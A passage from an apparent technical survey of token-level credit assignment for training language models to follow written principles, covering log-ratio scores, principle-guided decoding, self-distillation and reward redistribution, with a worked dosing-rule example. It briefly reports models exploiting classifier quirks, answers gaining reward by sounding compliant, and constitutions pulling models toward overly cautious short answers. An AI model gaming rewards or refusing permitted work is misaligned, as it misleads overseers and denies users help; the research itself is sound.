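$$\ell_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, C, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The response stays the same in both passes, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. If "50" has a probability of 0.20 without R2 and 0.02 with it, its score is $\ln(0.02/0.20) = \ln(0.1)$, or about -2.3. A score of zero means the rule doesn't change the token's probability, and a positive score means the rule makes the token more likely.

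Here are invented probabilities for the whole phrase, again with one token per word:

| Token | Without R2 | With R2 | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.30 | 0.06 | -1.61 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | -2.30 |
| mg | 0.95 | 0.94 | -0.01 |
| twice | 0.40 | 0.38 | -0.05 |
| a | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| day | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the drop falls on "take" and "50". After "take 50", the model gives "mg" a high probability even with R2 in its prompt, so "mg" scores almost zero, although it completes the violation and had a passage score of 0.97 in the earlier example. The log-ratio score marks where the response departs from what the model would have written under the rule, which may be only part of the offending passage.

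Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the scores add up exactly:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid x, C)}{P(r \mid x)}$$

The total for these six words is -3.97, so R2 makes the phrase about 53 times less likely. This method gets the total by adding the token scores, whereas reward redistribution starts with a grade for the whole response and has to divide it among the tokens.

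The marker that ends a response is also a token, so this score can detect an omission. If the assistant stops after "day" with probability 0.60 without R3 and 0.05 with it, the end marker scores about -2.5.

### What the total measures

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to put R2 in the prompt, generates a response, and shows a reader only the question and the response. By Bayes' rule, the reader's odds that R2 was in the prompt should be

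$$\frac{P(C \mid x, r)}{P(\text{no } C \mid x, r)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{no } C)} \times \frac{P(r \mid x, C)}{P(r \mid x)}$$

With a fair coin the first factor is 1, so the log odds are the sum of the token scores. For "take 50 mg twice a day" the odds are $e^{-3.97} \approx 0.019$, or a chance of about 2%. The sum rule also holds for every prefix, so each token's score is how much that token shifts the log odds.

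So the total measures how strongly the text suggests that the principle was in the prompt, not whether the text complies with it. The two agree only to the extent that the principle changes the model's text by making it comply, and a rule in a prompt usually changes the text in other ways too.

R2 reads like a warning, so a model that sees it may well become more formal throughout. Suppose the assistant opens with "Sure!" 30% of the time without R2 and 3% of the time with it. Then "Sure! The leaflet in the box gives the dose for your age" complies with R2, since it states no dose, but its first word scores -2.3, the same as "50" did. An answer that opens "I understand your concern, and your safety comes first" and then gives the dose breaks R2, but it can still get a positive score. If R2 makes that opening 100 times more likely, the opening contributes +4.6. If the dose still contributes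 -3.97, the total is +0.63, which implies about a 65% chance that R2 was in the prompt.

The score also depends on the model's ability to apply the rule. If R2 barely changes the model's probabilities, every token scores near zero, including the dose.

### Rewarding the change in a classifier's probability

A method from 2024 used the same piece of Bayes' rule with a classifier in place of the prompt. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, wanted to train a model to write text with a chosen attribute $A$, such as positive sentiment. Bayes' rule gives

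$$\log \frac{P(r_t \mid A, r_{<t})}{P(r_t \mid r_{<t})} = \log P(A \mid r_{\le t}) - \log P(A \mid r_{<t})$$

The left side is a log-ratio score with "the text has the attribute" in place of the principle. The right side is the change in a classifier's log probability of the attribute when token $t$ is added. Even a very positive token gets a small score if it follows an already glowing review, because the classifier's probability was high before it.

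Their method, TOLE, rewards each token by the plain difference between the two probabilities, passed through a sigmoid. A model trained on such rewards can learn to exploit the classifier's quirks, so TOLE sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise within each band, which blurs small differences and keeps large ones. When there are several attributes, a small extra network sets each classifier's weight at each token.

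The experiments used GPT2-large, an old, small model. When the prompt was negative and the target positive, 69.4% of TOLE's outputs had the right sentiment, compared with 47.3% for the better of two methods that reward the whole text. When the prompt was positive and the target negative, the gap was smaller, with 72.8% for TOLE and 70.5% for the better whole-text method. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the highest toxicity among 25 samples averaged 0.527 for the untrained model, 0.237 for the better whole-text method and 0.206 for TOLE.

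The classifier learns from examples of the attribute itself, so a change of tone shouldn't raise the score unless the classifier fails to separate tone from the attribute. However, it needs labelled data for every attribute, which the prompt-based score does not.

### Principle-guided decoding

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, use the log-ratio score to choose tokens as the model writes. Their method, OPAD, first appeared in February 2025 and involves no training. At each step it

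1. runs the model twice, with and without the principle in the prompt, to get two probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary;
2. computes the log ratio $\ell_t(v)$ of the two;
3. multiplies the probability with the principle by $\exp(\ell_t(v)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the results add up to one;
4. picks a token and adds it to both prompts.

In symbols,

$$P_{\text{OPAD}}(v) \propto P(v \mid x, C, r_{<t}) \left( \frac{P(v \mid x, C, r_{<t})}{P(v \mid x, r_{<t})} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

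Adding a principle to the prompt changes the model's token probabilities, and OPAD shifts them further in the same direction. Suppose that after "take", adding R2 lowers the probability of "50" from 0.20 to 0.02, raises that of "the" (as in "the amount on the label") from 0.10 to 0.40, and lowers all other tokens proportionally, from a total of 0.70 to 0.58. With $\beta = 1$, OPAD gives "50" a probability of about 0.001 and "the" about 0.77. A larger $\beta$ makes the additional shift smaller.

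The published reward also adds the log ratio of the previous token. As printed, this term has no effect, because the previous token is already fixed and its ratio, the same for every candidate, cancels in the rescaling. But Zhu and colleagues report that including it raised OPAD's win rate over ordinary prompting from 30.3% to 35.8% on one model and from 30.3% to 38.3% on another, so their program probably computes something other than the printed formula.

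OPAD assumes that the model knows enough to answer well, and that putting the principle in the prompt moves it only part of the way toward a good answer. The theoretical argument adds three conditions. The model's text without the principle must be a poor match for the text people want, the principle must describe that text well, and the model must be able to produce without the principle anything it can produce with it. Zhu and colleagues argue that, under these conditions, moving the model away from its default brings it closer to what people want. The proof is loose, because a model can move away from a bad default in many ways, and only the second condition gives any reason to expect this one to be an improvement. They concede that the first condition may not hold for general helpfulness and safety, since chat models have already been trained for those.

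Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD on two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, using 400 prompts from each dataset. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of answers, with ties allowed.

| OPAD compared with | Task | Vicuna: win / lose | Mistral: win / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle in the prompt only | Dialogue | 35.8% / 23.5% | 38.3% / 22.3% |
| The principle in the prompt only | Summaries | 34.8% / 26.3% | 38.8% / 31.0% |
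| Best of 16 answers, chosen by a reward model | Dialogue | 25.3% / 36.3% | 30.0% / 26.3% |

The largest gains came on a dataset of personas. With Vicuna-7B and a different judge model, OPAD won 56.0% of comparisons with ordinary prompting and lost 7.5%. Under these principles, the model has to act as, for example, "a poet with infectious charm" or a witty talk show host. Such principles require a particular tone, so the score should respond to tone. For R2, that response would be a side effect. None of these comparisons measures how often the model broke a specific prohibition.

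Strengthening the principle's effect by lowering $\beta$ soon makes responses worse. On the persona tasks, the loss rate rose from 7.3% with $\beta = 2$ to 18.8% with $\beta = 1$ and 48.8% with $\beta = 0.5$. Zhu and colleagues warn that strict adherence can make the text formulaic. Larger models gain less, presumably because they already follow the prompt. OPAD's win rate over ordinary prompting on the persona tasks fell to 39.5% at 33 billion parameters. The second pass roughly doubles the time per token, from 36.9 to 73.1 milliseconds for Vicuna.

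### Self-distillation with principles and rubrics

A developer may prefer to do that extra work once, in training. In self-distillation, the model first answers an ordinary prompt. A copy of the same model then gets extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution or a set of rules, and computes the probability of each token in that answer. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that it eventually behaves as if it had the extra text. Researchers call the first model the student and the copy the teacher, though the two may differ only in their prompts.

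*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the common form of the update, which weights each token in the student's answer by the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. When the teacher's extra text is a principle and the two models share the same parameters, this weight is the score $\ell_t$. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

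A negative score lowers the probability of the student's token but doesn't indicate what should replace it. As Song and Zheng explain, penalising one token raises the raw scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If "50" is penalised and "100" is the assistant's next most probable token, most of the increase goes to "100", which breaks R2 just as badly. Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary avoids this but needs far more data from the teacher.

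Several groups have applied the method to written rules. *PolicyAlign* (2026) puts a safety policy in the teacher's prompt and minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher:

$$\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, C, r_{<t})\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_t]$$

The average is over tokens that the student produces, so reducing this divergence raises the average log-ratio score of the student's own text. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) searches through candidate safety prompts and keeps those that change the teacher's behaviour most. This should give a strong signal, but a large change helps only if it is mostly towards compliance.

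Two papers suggest that adding principles to the prompt often changes more than compliance. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that refusal guidelines in the teacher's prompt cause large shifts in style, which dilute the safety signal with irrelevant tokens. This is the same problem as with "Sure!", but here it affects the training signal. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) found that a constitution in the prompt pulls the teacher towards short, overly cautious answers, and that minimising reverse KL exaggerates the effect in the student. It proposes fine-tuning the teacher before distilling from it. On 12 benchmarks with three models that handle both images and text, this improved safety and helpfulness over the comparison methods.

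*EOPSA* also describes the teacher's guidance as collapsing late in a response that has already gone wrong. The table for R2 shows how this could happen. After "take 50", the rule hardly changes the probabilities of the later tokens, so they carry almost no signal.

In *RISED* (October 2026), Wang, Salekin and colleagues apply self-distillation to rubrics, which are short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. They trained agents to carry out household tasks in a text game, shop on a simulated website and query databases. The main experiments used 59 rubrics, including "revises plan after failure" as a good behaviour and "repeats failed action" as a bad one. A judge model marks which behaviours each attempt shows. The teacher's prompt then includes the descriptions of up to six good behaviours, the most frequent in that attempt and in other attempts at the same task.

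The loss for each token in an attempt is

$$\rho_t \left( e^{\ell_t} - 1 - \ell_t \right)$$

where $\rho_t$ corrects for the attempt having come from a slightly older version of the model. It is zero when student and teacher agree. It looks like a new kind of score, but when one differentiates it, including the $\rho_t$, the exponentials cancel and the update is

$$\rho_t\, \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

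with $\theta$ for the student's weights. Each token therefore moves up or down in proportion to its log-ratio score, as in the survey's formula.

RISED leaves bad behaviours out of the teacher's extra text, where mixing them with good ones lowered performance. When bad behaviours outnumber good ones in an environment, RISED lists them as things to avoid in the prompt for the next round of attempts, which both student and teacher see. If the same holds for rules of conduct, prohibitions such as R1 and R2 might work better as descriptions of what the assistant should do.

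RISED combines self-distillation with a method for selecting training data, so its overall gain, from 48.4% to 54.2% of tasks completed with a 3-billion-parameter model, doesn't isolate the effect of self-distillation. A simpler comparison added self-distillation with all rubrics to ordinary reinforcement learning. Completion rose from 48.4% to 51.4% on the same model and from 51.6% to 57.4% on a 4-billion-parameter model, although the second baseline varied a lot between runs. The extra signal is useful because about 63% of groups of attempts at the same task had identical rewards, and the ordinary method learns from differences in reward within a group. All of the rubrics describe how to complete a task, and the tests measure task success, not compliance with principles.

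### When the token signals mislead

The most careful work on the reliability of these signals comes from research on reasoning. The five studies below tested mathematics, science, coding, tool use or reasoning about images, and none tested principles of conduct. Their results apply to such principles only where whatever caused them would also be present.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, asked in August whether the teacher's extra text works because of what it says. The usual method shows the teacher the solution to the problem that the student is working on. They gave it a solution to some other problem, told it that this was not a hint, and trained as before. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition:

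| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| (No training) | 21.1% |
| Final answer to the same problem | 17.9% |
| Full solution to the same problem | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 30.6% |
| One fixed algebra solution | 31.9% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 34.9% |
| A solution to 1+1 | 5.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 20.2% |

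The student learned more from a flawed solution to an unrelated problem than from the correct solution to the right one. Each row comes from a single training run, so the order of the top three means little. But the token scores evidently reflected the form of the added text much more than its information, which is the same error as mistaking tone for compliance.

The experiment suggests a control for principles. One could compare R2 with an unrelated rule of similar length and sternness, such as one about date formats, rather than with no rule. Any change of tone that both rules cause would cancel out, leaving a difference closer to the effect of R2 itself.

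*DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small student can learn more from the ratio when some tokens are left out at random. The paper studies ordinary distillation, with a separate, larger model as the teacher, but its token score has the same form. A 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 38.4% on a mathematics test after learning from a random 80% of the tokens in its answers, compared with 30.2% after learning from all of them. The difference was much smaller for a student as large as the teacher, which scored 72.6% with a random 30% of tokens and 71.2% with all of them. A small student apparently can't absorb so many noisy corrections.

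Much of the noise came from rare tokens. A token that goes from 0.08 to 0.8 and one that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 both score $\ln 10$, although the second is negligible either way. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens with the largest scores, a fifth of them had a probability of at most 1% under both models, and that fifth supplied half of the total signal. Replacing them with the next-best tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%. DIAL-OPD therefore ranks tokens by

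$$|\ell_t|^{1-\alpha}\, |q_t - p_t|^{\alpha}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Setting $\alpha = 0$ ranks by the log ratio alone and $\alpha = 1$ by the plain gap.

Weighting by probability reduces noise from odd word choices, but it also hides violations that are rare and serious. If R1 lowers the probability of an insulting word from 0.001 to 0.0001, the word's log ratio is -2.3, the same as for "50" under R2. But the difference in probability is only 0.0009, compared with 0.18 for "50", so a scorer that used the difference would almost ignore the insult.

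In May 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested individual tokens more directly in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*. They took a model's correct solutions and found places where the teacher, which could see the answer, was uncertain among several next tokens. They inserted the teacher's preferred alternatives and let the model continue without the answer. If the continuations usually went wrong, they counted the teacher's guidance there as unreliable.

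Unreliable places came early in the solution. Position alone separated them from the others with an accuracy of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, while measures of the teacher's uncertainty reached at most 0.57. However, only 8 of the 279 places were unreliable, and the confidence interval for position runs from 0.66 to 0.95. Giving later tokens more weight in training raised scores on two competitions by about one point and left an easier test unchanged. This weighting probably shouldn't be used in safety training, where *EOPSA* found that guidance fails on the later tokens. A dose in the first sentence already determines whether a response complies with R2, whereas a proof can still continue in many ways after its start.

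In *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning that gives one reward per answer. Self-distillation learned faster at first, scoring 56.4% on the mathematics test after the first stage, while reinforcement learning scored 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, self-distillation had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and 9.9% on tool use, while reinforcement learning finished above the starting model in every category. When they updated the teacher from the student's latest weights at the fastest rate tested, the model collapsed in the third stage. Quirks of formatting and phrasing pass from student to teacher and back, and training on every token reinforces them. A cautious tone caused by a constitution could build up in the same way, though they did not test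 a constitution.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that their self-distilled models began to mention a "reference solution" that was given only to the teacher. They prove that if the teacher's extra text varies between cases in ways the student can't predict, part of the gap between student and teacher can never close. They argue that continued training then pushes the student to guess at the hidden text. By the same theorem, that part of the gap is zero when the teacher is always given the same principle, because the extra text doesn't vary. It would return if rubrics were chosen separately for each attempt, as in RISED.

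Their remedy uses a check of the final answer to decide whether the tokens become more or less likely, and uses the teacher's ratio only to set how much each token's probability changes. For a principle, the check would be a judge's grade of the finished response. A polite opening could still get too much of the credit or blame, but it could no longer cause a response that violates the principle to be rewarded.

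## Dividing a whole-response score among its tokens

A grade for a finished response shows whether it complied, but a developer who trains on that grade also has to decide which tokens to make more or less likely. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, assigns the whole grade to the last token, and the training algorithm then has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed. Reward redistribution instead divides the grade into per-token amounts that add up to it. The best-known redistribution methods date from 2024, and research from 2026 suggests that some of them helped training even though their per-token amounts were mostly noise.

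The grade normally comes from a reward model, a language model with a scoring head that gives a response one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If $R(x, r)$ is the score, $r^+$ the preferred response and $r^-$ the other, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, r^+) - R(x, r^-)\big)$$

which falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. These pairs usually reflect general preference, so the score mixes accuracy, tone, helpfulness and safety. To get a compliance score for R2, a developer would need pairs in which the better response is the one that follows R2.

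Let $R_t$ be the reward model's score on the prefix $r_{\le t}$, $R_0$ its score on the prompt alone, and $d_t$ the amount that token $t$ receives.

### Differences between successive scores

A causal reward model can score every prefix in the same pass that grades the full response. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give each token the change in score when it arrives:

$$d_t = R_t - R_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = R_T - R_0$$

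When the token scores are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus $R_0$, the score of the prompt with no answer. $R_0$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response scores highest.

Nectar is a dataset of ranked answers to questions. On it, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached an average reward of 1.455 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 3.475 with PPO and RED. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, adding RED raised the model's win rate against the starting model from 33.5% to 59.5% and lowered its loss rate from 31.5% to 20.5%. The benefit is hard to see with two newer base models. RED raised the win rate by 6.5 percentage points and the loss rate by 6 for one, and the win rate by 5 points and the loss rate by 6.5 for the other.

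Li and colleagues also trained with separate models of helpfulness and harm. RED raised the share of safe answers in four of five comparisons, in one case from 58.2% to 65.3% and in another by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the fifth, which used a different training algorithm, the share fell from 44.2% to 37.0% while the helpfulness score rose.

### Attention weights and implicit rewards

A reward model's attention weights measure how strongly it draws on each earlier token when it computes its state at the last one. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) averages these weights over the attention heads of the final layer and divides the score in proportion, a method called attention-based credit, or ABC:

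$$d_t = \alpha_t R_T, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Because no weight is negative, every share has the same sign as the total. If a response gets a negative score for stating a dose, a harmless sentence in it such as "Drink plenty of water" also gets a negative share. Likewise, any bad passage gets a positive share when the response's score is positive.

In the RED experiments on Nectar, ABC did worse than plain PPO, with an average reward of -0.428 for the LLaMA model. On a summarising task, though, GPT-4 preferred ABC's summaries to the starting model's 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for PPO's. A large attention weight shows only that the network used a token, perhaps to identify the topic.

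Another division needs no reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs directly, and the trained model then defines an implicit reward. With $P_\theta$ for the trained model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before training,

$$R(x, r) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}, \qquad d_t = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}$$

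This is a log-ratio score with training in place of the principle in the prompt, so the token amounts add up exactly.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, object that such rewards reflect how likely a text is, not how good it is. DPO only requires the whole preferred response to outscore the whole rejected one, so the openings can score alike. In their illustration, "PV cells absorb sunlight during the day" and "PV cells discharge mystical energy absorbed from" each get token rewards that total 5.0. A proper comparison of two prefixes of equal length must add the value of the best continuation to the token rewards so far, so the token rewards alone don't rank unfinished answers.

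One suggested method cuts both responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one, which makes early tokens count for more. In the best case, this raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following that corrects for length, from 12.9% to 24.7%.

### Learning from repairs

If someone fixes a bad response with as few changes as possible, the changed words are good candidates for the fault. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, had Claude 2 make minimal edits to the less preferred response in each pair. They then trained a model to give each token a reward, with the response's score defined as the average:

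$$R(x, r) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t$$

The loss is the pairwise one above, with the edited version as the preferred response. Suppose the editor changes "take 50 mg twice daily" to "take what the label says". Both versions have five tokens, including "take". If "take" gets the same reward in both, it cancels, and the loss acts only on the other four tokens in each. This pair still constrains only the difference between the two versions' average token rewards. To learn that "50" matters more than "daily", the model needs other pairs with different edits.

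The trained chat model won 51.6% of comparisons with a reference model and ordinary PPO won 46.5%, but a version that used the same edited data with one reward for the whole response won 51.2%. Each figure has an error of 1.8 points, so nearly all of the gain seems to have come from the edited data's cleaner pairs rather than token rewards. Token rewards did cut the time PPO needed from four hours to two. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for their way of allocating the reward.

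*TLCR* (2024) has GPT-4 revise the rejected response after seeing the preferred one. Tokens that GPT-4 deletes or replaces count as negative, tokens it adds count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A classifier learns to output $D_t$, the probability that a token is positive, with one half as the target for neutral tokens. Each token's reward is then

$$d_t = 2D_t - 1$$

which runs continuously from -1 to 1. Earlier methods gave every token -1, 0 or 1.

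On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, the model trained with TLCR scored 5.04. PPO with whole-response rewards scored 4.68, and a version of TLCR with fixed rewards scored 4.89. Training on GPT-4's revisions with whole-response rewards scored only 4.21, so the token rewards seem to have mattered here, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The classifier matched held-out labels 81.4% of the time, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits. It therefore learned GPT-4's editing habits, and it is still unclear whether people would mark the same tokens.

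TLCR's token rewards don't have to sum to a set total, so strictly speaking it isn't reward redistribution, and longer answers can receive more reward. The model wrote longer answers when the experimenters removed the negative rewards, because more positive tokens meant more reward, and shorter answers when they removed the positive ones.

Edits also give odd scores for R3. The smallest repair only adds a sentence about the pharmacist, so every token of the violating answer is scored as neutral and all the credit goes to the added sentence.

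In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train a model to rewrite wrong solutions with few changes. They then use the model's probability for each original token, minus one half, as that token's reward. They limit this reward to between -0.1 and 0 in wrong solutions and between 0 and 0.5 in correct ones, so that a wrong solution loses reward only at its errors. Their full method did best on average in question answering and mathematics, but removing the token rewards lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 0.7 points on three tests and raised it by 0.2 on a fourth.

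### Training the score at every prefix

RED depends on prefix scores, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't optimize. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested these scores by having reward models compare the first halves of two responses. Seven ordinary reward models picked the half from the better response between 48% and 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. On full responses, the same models were right 84% to 94% of the time. The RED experiments used different reward models with the same kind of training, so many of the score differences RED relied on were probably noise.

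Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling or TCRM, trains the score at every prefix to equal the expected final score:

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R_T \mid x, r_{\le t}\,]$$

It adds two penalties to the pairwise loss, each with a small weight:

$$\sum_{t} (R_t - R_T)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t} (R_{t-1} - R_t)^2$$

In both, training moves the earlier score towards the later one and holds the later one fixed.

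The first penalty works much like training a classifier on copied labels, because the average squared error is smallest when a prefix's score equals the mean final score of the responses that begin with it. The second penalty makes each score the expected value of the next, so the second-to-last score is the expected final score, and so, in turn, is every earlier score.

The difference $R_t - R_{t-1}$ has the same formula as RED's token reward, but it now measures how much the token changes the expected grade. Accuracy on half-responses rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy on full responses stayed within about half a point of the ordinary models' accuracy. DPO-style reward models reached 74% to 80% on half-responses but only 78% to 84% on full ones.

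In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 should be. The ordinary reward model's score fluctuates throughout, while TCRM's score drops sharply at the error and partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct.

Nikulkov also tested TCRM on finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, using the ProcessBench measure described earlier. After training on mathematics with labels for final answers only, TCRM scored 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best DPO-style model and 24.7 for ABC. A model of similar size trained with labels for individual steps scored 73.5. TCRM trained on general preference data scored 23.7, so good prefix scores in ordinary conversation didn't transfer to this task.

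The score is a forecast of the final reward, which Nikulkov distinguishes from the quality of the prefix. It changes when the text reveals something about the likely outcome, and this can happen before or after the fault. When the question is the capital of Italy and the answer is "It is Rome", the score falls during "It is", because those words are less promising than a direct answer, though not wrong. It then rises sharply at "Rome". The score also often jumps at the marker that ends the response, because until then the model could still add a correction or a mistake. Nikulkov's tests also show that the scores only approximate the expected value, since the remaining errors correlate with the scores.

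In reinforcement learning, a single TCRM model could replace both the reward model and the separate network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which cut peak memory by 27%. A version with a small trainable add-on saved about the same memory. A judge preferred the chat model trained with that version 33.7% of the time and an ordinarily trained one 34.3%. The reward in these runs still came from the last token, so they don't test whether the per-token changes would make better rewards.

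### Two divisions of the same score

Suppose the assistant tells a member of the public "take 50 mg twice daily", and each word is one token. A grader gives the answer -1 for breaking R2 and would have given 0 for complying. The table below uses invented numbers to show two ways of dividing the -1 among the tokens. Each running total starts at 0 before the first word.

| Token | Running total, blaming the dose | Share | Running total, blaming "take" | Share | Difference in totals |
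|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0 | 0 | -0.7 | -0.7 | -0.7 |
| 50 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.9 | -0.2 | -0.5 |
| mg | -1 | -0.6 | -1 | -0.1 | 0 |
| twice | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| daily | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Sum* | | *-1* | | *-1* | |

One division puts all the blame on "50 mg", and the other puts most of it on a word that could have led to "take what the label says".

This freedom is general. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each prefix, with $\Phi = 0$ for the empty prefix and for every finished response. Starting from any division $d_t$, define

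$$d'_t = d_t + \Phi(r_{\le t}) - \Phi(r_{<t})$$

When the new amounts are added up, each intermediate value of $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t + \Phi(r_{\le T}) - \Phi(r_{\le 0}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t$$

The last column of the table shows $\Phi$. The converse also holds, because given any two divisions of a response's score, the difference between their running totals is zero at both ends and turns one division into the other. The total therefore does not constrain which tokens get the blame. Even the usual practice of assigning the whole score to the last token is a valid division, and here it puts all the blame on "daily".

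Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such differences to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which here means the next token. For text, the reason is simple. A policy's value is the average total reward of the responses it writes. If no response's total changes, no policy's average changes either, so the best policy is still the best. (If training discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per token, the added term has to be $\gamma\,\Phi(r_{\le t}) - \Phi(r_{<t})$.)

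The theorem applies to the best policy, not to how quickly training finds it. Real training runs stop long before reaching the best policy, so dividing the score among tokens can still help or hurt, as RED and ABC did on Nectar.

A test in the RED paper shows that token rewards may not need to be very accurate to be useful in training. Li and colleagues added random noise, with the same spread as the rewards themselves, to every token's reward except the last, then adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Training on these noisy rewards still worked better than training with the whole score on the last token. A division can therefore improve training even if it misplaces the violation, so if a developer used RED's token rewards to show a reviewer where the violation lies, better training results would not be evidence that the location was right.

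TCRM picks out one division, because the expected final score has a definite value at every prefix. But that value depends on which model writes the rest of the answer. With a cautious model, most of the penalty would fall on "50", but with a reckless one, the expected score might already be low before the first word, even though the five words are a violation for the same reason in both cases.

### A separate budget for each rule

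Later work in 2026 divides a separate score for each criterion. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, train on rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. The model writes several answers to each question. For criterion $j$, with $s_j$ points, the budget of an answer is

$$A_j = \frac{s_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)}{\sum_{k:\,s_k > 0} s_k}$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{z}_j$ is the average over all the answers. Suppose R1 and R2 carry one point each, and one of four polite answers states a dose. Its budget is $(1-1)/2 = 0$ for R1 and $(0-0.75)/2 = -0.375$ for R2, so the penalty comes from R2 alone.

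CoCA distributes each budget across tokens by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the criterion in the prompt. Tokens where the probabilities differ more get a larger share, and the shares average to the budget. As in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the comparison affects only the size of each share, and the verdict on the finished answer determines its sign.

Separating the two made a large difference. On seven tests of medicine and science, ordinary training on rubric scores raised the average from 55.3 to 60.3, while self-distillation, which also takes the sign from the probabilities, lowered it to 50.4. CoCA beat ordinary rubric training by 4.2% on average. Zhu and colleagues prove that their placement puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than an even spread does if the criterion changes predictions more, on average, at relevant tokens and the shares aren't too concentrated.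 Whether the first condition holds depends on the rule and the model. For example, R2 might well change the prediction at "Sure!" as much as at "50".

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use a similar comparison with a better control. Their method, MRTPO, keeps all the other constraints in the prompt and removes only the one it is placing, so the effect of simply having extra text partly cancels. For a token whose prediction changes by $q_t$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average change, the weight is

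$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar{q}}$$

The token weights average one, so the response keeps its total credit. In one database query that used ">=" instead of the correct ">", most of the penalty fell on the ">=" and the number after it. Training with MRTPO on prompts with five to thirteen constraints each raised the average score across several instruction-following tests from 61.4 to 62.5 for one model and from 56.7 to 57.4 for another. The second gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

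Other recent methods treat the sign of token credit and the response's total credit differently. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) gives every token in a reasoning step the step's reward, plus an amount that depends on the token's measured influence. It also considers a signed version that would penalise tokens that lower the reward. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) adds a multiple of the log-ratio score for a rubric to each token's credit. This changes the response's total credit, so an answer can gain credit overall merely by sounding as if the rubric had been in the prompt.

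CoCA and MRTPO come closest to a test on written principles. However, CoCA's criteria are specific to individual questions, and a program can check MRTPO's instruction-following constraints, whereas R2 applies to every question the assistant receives and depends on the operator's instructions. The experiments with RED, TLCR, Xu and colleagues' edits and TCRM's chat models used general human preference, which for RED and TLCR included a preference for harmless answers. Chen and colleagues tested only question answering and mathematics, and left alignment to future work.

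## Turning a stream of scores into a decision

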